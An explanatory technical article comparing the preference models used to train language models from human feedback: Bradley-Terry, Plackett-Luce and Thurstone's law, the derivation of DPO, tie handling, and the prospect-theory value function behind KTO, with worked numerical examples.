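# Preference models for alignment: Bradley-Terry, Plackett-Luce and prospect theory compared

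## What is a preference model, and where does it enter training?

A preference model is a formula that gives the probability of a human judgment as a function of scores assigned to the things being judged. Developers of large language models use preference models when they train a model on people's opinions of its answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People supply judgments such as "this answer is better than that one", but training requires numbers, and a preference model links the two through an assumption about how people judge. The best-known assumptions are the Bradley-Terry model for pairs, the Plackett-Luce model for rankings, and a family of value functions from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses.

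Developers turn to human judgment because pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, only teaches a model to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then produces fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with RLHF and other later training, answers in two sentences and stops. Most people who see both answers can recognise that the second is better, even though nobody can write a complete formula for what makes it so.

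### Three ways to judge the same responses

Suppose someone asks a language model why the sky is blue, and the model produces three responses. A is correct, short and clear. B is correct but long and full of jargon. C is friendly and wrong. A person can judge them in three ways:

- **A pair.** The person sees two responses and picks the better one: A over B.
- **A ranking.** The person puts all three in order: A, then B, then C.
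- **A thumbs up or down.** The person sees one response and approves or rejects it: up for A, or down for C. This is unpaired feedback.

These judgments carry different information. A ranking of $K$ responses implies $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons. For InstructGPT, the 2022 precursor to ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Neither a pairwise comparison nor a ranking shows whether the preferred response is good, because, as Lambert points out, all the responses may be wrong. A thumbs up records approval, but if a person approves of both A and B, it doesn't show which one they prefer.

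Developers also discard information on purpose. In its early RLHF work, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other, but then kept only which response the rater preferred.

### From judgments to scores

A preference model assumes that each response has a hidden score. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the first response's score minus the second's. If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and −1, a person prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and A to C with probability $\sigma(3) \approx 0.95$. Plackett-Luce extends this to whole rankings.

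Developers can't observe the scores, so they estimate them by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable. If 73 people out of 100 prefer A to B, the likelihood is highest when the gap between the two scores is just under 1. The judgments determine only this gap, since scores of 102 and 101 fit exactly as well as 2 and 1. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) proves the general result that adding any constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged.

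A real dataset has many thousands of prompts and often a single judgment for each pair, far too little to estimate every response's score on its own. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that produces one number. Writing $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss for a single judgment is

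$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. If the network scores the two responses equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when the preferred response leads by one point and rises to 1.31 when it trails by one. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. Because all prompts share the same network, a judgment about the sky also shifts the scores of answers about the sea, and this is how the model learns to score text that nobody has judged.

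### From scores to a trained model

The language model itself is a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. In standard RLHF, developers train the policy to produce responses with high scores while penalising it for drifting from a fixed starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

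KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the trained policy. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

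This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ gives each response its reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, divided by the sum $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. We can check this by writing the objective for one prompt in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

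The sky example shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and the scores are still 2, 1 and −1.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 23% | 52% | 25% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 96% | 4% | under 0.01% |

With a high penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the policy barely changes, and with a low penalty it puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring response. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward. The sum $Z(x)$ is easy to compute over three responses but infeasible over every possible text, so developers approximate the optimum by reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal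 policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around this loop by solving the formula for the reward. With $\rho_\pi(x,y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the result is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. In the row for $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio is 0.92 for A and −0.08 for B. The gap is 1, exactly the gap between their scores. A policy therefore carries its own scores, its implicit reward, and developers can fit those directly to the judgments. The result is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO):

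$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho_\pi(x,y_w) - \beta\,\rho_\pi(x,y_l)\big).$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward $\beta\,\rho_\pi$ in place of $r$. DPO doesn't require a separate reward model or sampling new responses from the policy during training.

### How much data, and how far it reaches

A method's sample complexity is the number of judgments it needs to reach a given accuracy with high probability. With 100 judgments of A against B, the estimated gap of about 1 is uncertain by roughly 0.44 in either direction at the 95% level, and halving that uncertainty takes four times as many judgments. Datasets have grown much larger. By Lambert's account, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,000 prompts, while the 2024 recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs.

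More data does not fix every error. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. This is an example of misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters matches the process that generated the data. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) identifies two approximations in standard RLHF. One replaces comparisons with individual scores, and the other relies on the reward model's scores for responses unlike any in its data.

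The severity of that second risk depends on coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those a good policy would produce. Raheja and Pochhi measure coverage by the ratio of how often a policy produces a response to how often the data-collecting process did. If a good policy gives some answer half the time and the data contain it once in a thousand responses, the ratio is 500 and coverage is poor. Global coverage requires such ratios to stay bounded for every possible policy, while partial coverage, a much weaker condition, requires this only for the best policy.

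Generalisation is accuracy beyond the judgments used for fitting, and the word hides three different tests:

- **New pairs.** The reward model has seen judgments about the sky question and must now compare two other answers to it, written by the same model.
- **New prompts.** The reward model must compare answers to a question that nobody judged.
- **Responses from the trained policy.** The reward model must score text that the policy writes after training has pushed it towards high scores.

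The last test differs from the other two because training actively searches for high scores and will find any response that the reward model overrates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization (2025)* measures the reward model's accuracy on responses that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning, each paired with the starting model's response to the same prompt. When the earlier data did not support the policy's response, the reward model picked the better of the pair 58%, 62% and 59% of the time in three runs, where chance is 50%. This is one experimental setting, but a review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training (2025)*, calls generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies the central obstacle in reward modelling.

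Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, argue that a fixed test set of labelled pairs covers too few of the cases a reward model will handle in use. They instead search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the pairs on which two reward models disagree most, and have a judge resolve those disagreements.

### Preference training in 2026

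Developers now use both RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution or running unit tests on code. They tend to use RLVR where such a check exists. The *Mellum2 Technical Report (2026)* says that every prompt in the model's training set had an unambiguous check, so its developers could avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". According to *What Broke & Why (2026)*, a book for practitioners, teams that train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning entirely.

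Preferences still matter wherever no program can grade the answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, see a growing reliance on RLHF for this reason, and Lambert reports that reasoning models still use large amounts of it. Training often combines preferences with checkable rewards. In the *A.X K2 Technical Report (2026)*, every reinforcement learning stage uses both, though an AI judge stands in for the humans. *Rufus-Air (2026)* also uses no new human labels. Its open recipe takes prompts from a public preference dataset but ignores the dataset's labels in training. Its rewards come from a reward model that another group had released, so it inherits that group's assumptions about human choice.

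### Three choices that are easy to confuse

Names such as "DPO" and "KTO" each cover three separate decisions: what to assume about human judgment, what data to collect, and what loss to minimise. KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, applies a prospect-theoretic value function to single responses marked desirable or undesirable. The table lists some combinations of these decisions that are in use or in the literature.

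| Method | Assumption | Judgments collected | What the loss fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Bradley-Terry | Pairs | A reward model, then a policy |
| InstructGPT | Bradley-Terry | Rankings, split into pairs | A reward model, then a policy |
| Ranking-based reward model | Plackett-Luce | Rankings | A reward model, then a policy |
| DPO | Bradley-Terry | Pairs | The policy directly |
| Ranking version of DPO | Plackett-Luce | Rankings | The policy directly |
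| KTO | Prospect-theoretic value function | Thumbs up or down | The policy directly |

Standard RLHF and DPO both assume the Bradley-Terry model and train on pairwise comparisons. They differ only in what they fit, which is a reward model in RLHF and the policy itself in DPO. InstructGPT collected rankings but did not adopt a ranking model. A developer with pairs can also use KTO by marking each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. Raheja and Pochhi add that the method of restraining the policy, such as the KL penalty, can vary independently of the preference model. If KTO trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings beats DPO trained on pairs, the cause could be the psychological assumptions, the data or the loss, and only an experiment that varies one while holding the others fixed can separate them.

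## What do Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce assume about how people choose?

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce both assume that every response has a fixed score, but that a person perceives this score with a random error and prefers whichever response seems best at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model. Both models assume the same error distribution, and they differ only in that Bradley-Terry describes comparisons of two responses and Plackett-Luce describes rankings of several.

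The idea goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* started from the fact that an observer can give different answers when comparing the same two specimens on different occasions. Thurstone used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the specimens were. A specimen chosen over another 95% of the time is probably further ahead than one chosen 55% of the time.

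### A score plus noise

Write $s_i$ for the score of response $i$. The person perceives

$$u_i = s_i + \varepsilon_i$$

and picks the response with the largest $u_i$. The errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from one distribution. Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce follow if that distribution is the Gumbel distribution, for which $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. Its density looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

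Response $i$ wins with a perceived value of $u$ if every other response falls below $u$. Because the errors are independent, the probability of this is a product:

$$\prod_{j \ne i} \exp\!\big(-e^{-(u - s_j)}\big) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-u}\sum_{j \ne i} e^{s_j}\Big).$$

Multiplying by the density of $u_i$ and adding up over all values of $u$ gives

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_i - u} \exp\!\Big(-e^{-u}\sum_{j} e^{s_j}\Big)\, du = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

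where the sums now include $i$ itself. The substitution $v = e^{-u}$ turns the integral into a simple exponential one. With only two responses, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B).$$

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. They gave each item a positive "worth" $w_i = e^{s_i}$, so that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$. According to Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, Ernst Zermelo seems to have already proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929.

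### From one pick to a full ranking

Plackett-Luce builds a ranking from the top. The person picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest and continues until none remain. If the final order is $1, 2, \dots, K$, its probability is

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

The person can use the same set of errors for every pick. Under Gumbel noise, $e^{-u_i}$ behaves like the waiting time of an alarm clock that rings at random with rate $e^{s_i}$, and the response that seems best is the one whose clock rings first. When that clock rings, the others are no closer to ringing than they were at the start, so second place is chosen from the remaining responses by the same rule.

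Bradley and Terry had the ranking formula for three items in 1952. R. Duncan Luce derived the rule for single picks from an axiom in 1959, and Robin Plackett published the general ranking model in 1975. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) apply this model to rankings of language model responses. They note that it reduces to Bradley-Terry when $K = 2$, because the first factor of the ranking probability is the pair formula and the second equals 1, since only one response is left.

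Suppose that A, B and C have evenly spaced scores of 2, 1 and 0. A beats B with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. The ranking A, B, C has probability

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e + 1} \times \frac{e}{e + 1} = 0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486.$$

Multiplying the three pair probabilities gives a slightly lower number, 0.471. Both calculations include the factor 0.731 for B beating C, so they differ only in the probability that A beats both B and C. In a single ranking, A has the same error draw against B and C. If A has beaten B, that draw was probably high, which raises A's chance of also beating C from 0.881 to 0.910. A then beats both with probability 0.665. In three separate comparisons, the person draws new errors each time, so A's result against B doesn't affect its chance against C, and A beats both with probability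 $0.731 \times 0.881 = 0.644$.

Separate comparisons can also contradict one another, which a ranking cannot do:

| Outcome | One ranking (Plackett-Luce) | Three separate comparisons (Bradley-Terry) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| A cycle | 0 | 0.127 |

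One could instead discard the cycles and rescale the remaining products to add up to 1. Bradley describes a ranking model of this type that he published with R. N. Pendergrass in 1960. That model gives the order A, B, C a probability of 0.539. The pair probabilities alone therefore don't determine a ranking's probability, and a developer who splits rankings into pairs and fits them as separate comparisons is using an approximation.

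Plackett-Luce also assumes that people rank responses from best to worst. If a person instead eliminates the worst response first, following the same rule with the scores reversed, the probability of the order A, C, B is 0.216 rather than 0.179.

### How much depends on the shape of the noise

Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors, with equal spread in his simplest version, Case V. If the scale is set so that A still beats B with probability 0.731, then A beats C with probability 0.891, compared with 0.881 under Bradley-Terry, and the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.485, compared with 0.486. These differences are too small to detect in most datasets. Bradley reports that the two models gave very similar results when researchers fitted both to comparisons of typewriter carbon papers.

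Bradley-Terry and the matching normal model diverge when one response scores much higher than the other. At a score gap of 4, Bradley-Terry gives the weaker response a 1.8% chance of winning, while the normal model gives it 0.7%. This difference means a mislabelled comparison can distort the normal model's fit more. Its pull on the score gap keeps growing the more it contradicts the model's scores, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss caps that pull.

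*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proves that other error distributions produce exactly the same pair probabilities as the Gumbel. Once people also choose among three items, only the Gumbel reproduces Luce's rule. So even a large set of pairwise judgments that fits Bradley-Terry perfectly doesn't show that Plackett-Luce will describe the same people's rankings.

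### One score per response

Both models give each response a single score, regardless of who judges it or where it appears on the screen. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters always prefer the short answer to a question and 40 always prefer the long one. Bradley-Terry fits a score gap of 0.41, just as it would if each rater chose the short answer 60% of the time. Thurstone saw this problem when he extended his law from one observer to many. He considered the extension safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens.

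The order in which responses are shown can also affect which one people choose. Developers often show each pair in both orders to cancel any advantage of coming first, but Bradley warns that this correction is not exact. If being shown first adds 1 to a response's score and A's true lead is 2, A wins 95.3% of the time when shown first and 73.1% when shown second. The average, 84.2%, corresponds to a lead of only 1.67.

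### Consistent order, and gaps that add up

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences, but a reasonable judge can still produce one. Imagine a rater who ranks three responses on accuracy, clarity and tone, and who prefers whichever response wins on two of the three:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

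A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone. Judges of language models sometimes produce such cycles.

The assumption is stricter than a ban on cycles, because the gaps must add up. If A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C 73.1% of the time, then A must beat C 88.1% of the time. A result of 75% would respect the order and still contradict the model. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, call the corresponding condition on pairs Luce's Product Rule. It requires that

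$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C).$$

In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, each side equals 0.064. Cycles can still arise by chance, but they are equally likely in both directions.

Some real data pass this test. Bradley analyses 372 judgments from a taste test of four versions of a product, covering five of the six possible pairs. The model has to fit five proportions with only three score differences. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted model predicts 115.9. If Bradley-Terry were true, chance would produce a worse overall fit about 36% of the time. The model also predicts that tasters would prefer version 3 to version 4, the pair nobody compared, about 62% of the time. Bradley writes that the model usually fitted well in his work on food and consumer testing, and that where it failed, one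 item often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Responses to a prompt differ in far more ways than four versions of one food, so this record is weak evidence that the model fits language model data.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under the Luce formula, the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{s_A}/e^{s_B}$, whatever other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is the substance of Luce's 1959 axiom. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) note that the property characterises Luce's model, so choice probabilities that satisfy it must also follow the Luce formula.

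In the standard counterexample to Luce's rule, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and chooses each half the time. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The commuter should still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. But Luce's rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so it predicts that the commuter will choose each option a third of the time. The rule similarly underestimates how often a rater will choose a distinctive answer when a language model also offers several near-copies of another.

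Normally distributed errors give the same wrong answer here. If three options have equal scores and independent errors from any one distribution, each wins a third of the time by symmetry. The problem is the assumption that errors are independent. A commuter who feels like taking the red bus this morning feels the same about the blue one, so the errors for the two buses should be correlated.

Yellott offers an argument for the axiom. Suppose someone can choose coffee, tea or milk, and each drink is then replaced with $k$ identical copies. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same, and Yellott proved that among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this. But when only the tea is duplicated, a model with Gumbel errors wrongly lowers the probability of choosing coffee, as it did with the buses.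 No model with independent, identically distributed errors can guarantee the first result without also making this mistake.

Experiments support the critics of the axiom. Steverson and colleagues cite work in which people's choices matched a model of the brain that violates the axiom because it scales each option's value by the values of the alternatives. The axiom doesn't directly constrain pairwise training data, though, because a pair contains no third option to add or remove. It becomes a testable restriction when raters rank several responses or pick the best of a set.

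### The same noise for every comparison

Bradley-Terry assumes that errors have the same spread for every response, so equal score gaps always produce equal win rates. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* challenges this assumption with an example of three handwriting specimens. A and B are easy to judge. Judges disagree widely about C, but its average quality equals B's. B beats A perhaps 90 or 95% of the time, while C beats A only perhaps 70 or 80% of the time, because many judges see C at its worst. Yet B and C each win half of the comparisons between them. Bradley-Terry can't fit all three results, because the even split forces B and C to have the same score, and they must then beat A equally often.

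Thurstone thought equal spread was plausible for lifted weights, which look alike, but "hardly likely" for specimens of English composition. Language model responses are much closer to English compositions, since a poem or a joke leaves far more room for disagreement than a plain factual answer.

His full law allows for this. It gives item $i$ its own spread $d_i$ and lets the errors of two items have a correlation $\rho$:

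$$s_1 - s_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2}.$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the win rate converted to standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Setting equal spreads and zero correlation gives Case V.

Correlated errors also explain a puzzle from *Algebraic decomposition of individual choice behavior*. A boy is indifferent between a bicycle and a pony. He nearly always chooses the same bicycle with a bell over the plain one, but he is still roughly indifferent between the bicycle with the bell and the pony. If he chooses the bell over the plain bicycle 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry fits a gap of 4.6 and predicts that the bicycle with the bell will also beat the pony 99% of the time. In Thurstone's law, the two bicycles have highly correlated errors, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is close to zero and a tiny gap is enough for a near-certain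 win. The same applies to a response and a copy with one typo corrected.

Estimating a separate spread for each item takes more data. Even with one correlation shared by all pairs, Thurstone needed at least five items, each compared many times with every other, to solve for the unknowns. Preference datasets often have one judgment per pair, so developers cannot estimate the spreads this way.

### Ties

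Neither model allows the answer "about the same". A rater who sees no difference must still choose, and the loss treats the coin flip as a real preference. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a repair in 1967. The person declares a winner only when one response seems better than the other by more than a threshold $\alpha$, which gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - P(A \succ B) - P(B \succ A).$$

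With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a gap of 1, A wins 62% of the time, B wins 18% and the rest are ties. Ties are most common when the scores are equal, at 24%. The threshold also raises A's share of the decided comparisons to 77%, from 73% under Bradley-Terry. Roger Davidson's 1970 alternative keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between A and B, in line with Luce's axiom. Bradley found that the two models gave very similar results in applications and called the choice between them a matter of intuitive appeal.

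*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) puts the Rao-Kupper formula into DPO, in a method called Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization. The loss for a clear preference is $-\log \sigma(\mu - \alpha)$, where $\mu$ is the difference in implicit reward and $\alpha$ is the Rao-Kupper threshold. The loss for a tie is the negative logarithm of the tie probability. This tie loss pulls the implicit rewards of the two responses together and has no effect once they are equal, whereas standard DPO would keep pushing one up and the other down. Rao and Kupper estimated the threshold from data, but Guo and colleagues fixed it at 0.5 after finding that values between 0.1 and 0.8 made little difference.

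They trained Mistral-7B on two datasets and measured how often the implicit reward picked the preferred response in unseen pairs:

| Training data | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

TODO leads by one to two points when the data contain ties. Only the Chatbot Arena labels come from people. GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, where a tie means two responses got the same score. Adding ties improved TODO's accuracy on Chatbot Arena but lowered it on UltraFeedback, so these results support modelling ties already in the data more strongly than collecting new ones.

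TODO also outperformed DPO on benchmarks when the training data contained no ties. Mistral-7B averaged 71.0 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning after TODO, compared with 66.2 after DPO. Without ties, TODO is DPO with a required margin of 0.5 in favor of the preferred response, so the margin produced this gain. With 20% ties, the gap shrank to 0.4 points. For Llama 3-8B, TODO led DPO by less than a point at every share of ties, and only one TODO run beat the model's average before preference training.

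### What the judgments leave undetermined

Even if every assumption holds and the data are unlimited, the judgments determine the scores only up to an added constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Statisticians choose this constant by convention. Bradley makes the worths add up to 1, and Thurstone takes one specimen as the zero point.

The convention is harmless within a prompt but can mislead across prompts. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives a small example in which an operator decides whether to keep or replace an engine. Keeping it has a true reward of 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage, and replacing it has a reward of −0.5 in both cases. Rawat computes the optimal policy and recovers the implicit rewards from it, as DPO would. Within each mileage level, the recovered gap between keeping and replacing matches the true gap exactly.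 But the recovered reward for keeping the engine is 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, which reverses the true order. Similarly, if a reward model scores an answer about cooking higher than one about tax law, that doesn't show that the cooking answer is better.

The unit of the scores is also arbitrary. If the error is $\tau\varepsilon_i$ instead of $\varepsilon_i$, the probability that A beats B becomes $\sigma\big((s_A - s_B)/\tau\big)$. Doubling all the scores and the noise together has no observable effect. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) therefore follows the usual practice of setting $\tau$ to 1, which makes the rater's noise the unit of the score.

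When developers train a policy, noisier labels act like a stronger KL penalty. Suppose careful raters prefer A to B 88% of the time, while hurried raters with twice the noise do so 73% of the time. The fitted score gap is 2 for the careful raters and 1 for the hurried raters, although the responses are the same. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, training on the careful raters' scores multiplies the odds of A against B by 7.4, while training on the hurried raters' scores multiplies them by 2.7.

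Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce can estimate how much better one response is than another only because raters sometimes make mistakes. If raters choose A over B every time, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the two scores grows, so no finite gap fits best. We can then tell that A is better, but not by how much.

### Do people judge outcomes or decisions?

Knox and colleagues keep the logistic formula but question what goes into it. They study reinforcement learning tasks in which people compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model scores a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Where actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

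$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V^*(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the total future reward that the best policy would collect from a given situation. A person prefers the first clip to the second with probability $\sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1)$.

Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has no regret, while the second has a regret of 4, two points for the steps taken and two for walking back. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

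Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid-world task and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward. Policies trained on rewards learned with the regret model also matched people's interests better. The regret model assumes that viewers can recognise good behaviour, which is less plausible where they lack expertise.

For ordinary language model training, the two theories make the same predictions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) states that this happens when both clips start in the same situation and run to the end, and chance plays no part in how the situation changes. Two complete responses to one prompt meet all these conditions. Their starting values are equal and cancel, and their final values are zero, so only the summed reward remains. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025)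 also reports that the standard method for language models follows from either theory. The predictions can differ when raters compare unfinished responses, or single turns in a conversation whose next message depends on the user. An agent that takes a sensible action but has bad luck would then score poorly on summed reward and well on regret.

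## What does prospect theory assume, and how does KTO use it?

Prospect theory assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and distort probabilities. KTO takes the reference point and an S-shaped value function from this theory. It leaves out the distortion of probabilities, and its default settings also leave out loss aversion.

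Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce describe how people choose between things that already have scores. Prospect theory describes an earlier step, in which people judge what an uncertain prospect, such as a lottery ticket, is worth. Kahneman and Tversky published the theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. Work on language models uses the revised version.

### Gains, losses and distorted odds

Standard theory values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, change both factors. People value changes from a reference point rather than their total wealth, and they multiply each value by a decision weight instead of the probability. A change of $x$ has the value

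$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & x < 0. \end{cases}$$

The median estimates were $\alpha = 0.88$, for both gains and losses, and $\lambda = 2.25$. A gain of 10 therefore has a subjective value of 7.6, and a loss of 10 has a value of −17.1. Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. A gain of 100 has a value of 57.5, only 7.6 times that of a gain of 10.

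One pair of questions shows why the theory needs a reference point. Subjects compared a 50-50 gamble to lose $20 or win $50 with a 50-50 gamble to lose $50 or win some larger amount. The median subject needed the larger amount to be $112 to find the gambles equally attractive, so it took $62 of extra winnings to make up for $30 of extra losses. When Tversky and Kahneman added $70 to the known amounts, which turned every outcome into a gain, $29 of extra winnings made up for the same $30 difference.

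Prospect theory gives no formula for the reference point. In experiments with money, the natural choice is the subject's current wealth. A language model's response has no obvious reference point, so anyone who applies the theory to text has to choose one.

Decision weights come from a second curve:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

with a median $\gamma$ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain counts as 5.5%, and a 99% chance counts as 91%. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is $w$ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus $w$ of the chance of doing better. With a 60% chance of $50 and a 20% chance of $100, the $100 gets a weight of 0.26 and the $50 gets only 0.35. The best outcome counts for more than its probability and the middling one for less.

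These estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In three one-hour sessions, a computer showed them gambles next to lists of sure amounts, and they chose between the gamble and each amount. The point where a student switched gave the gamble's cash equivalent.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median cash equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 |
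| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

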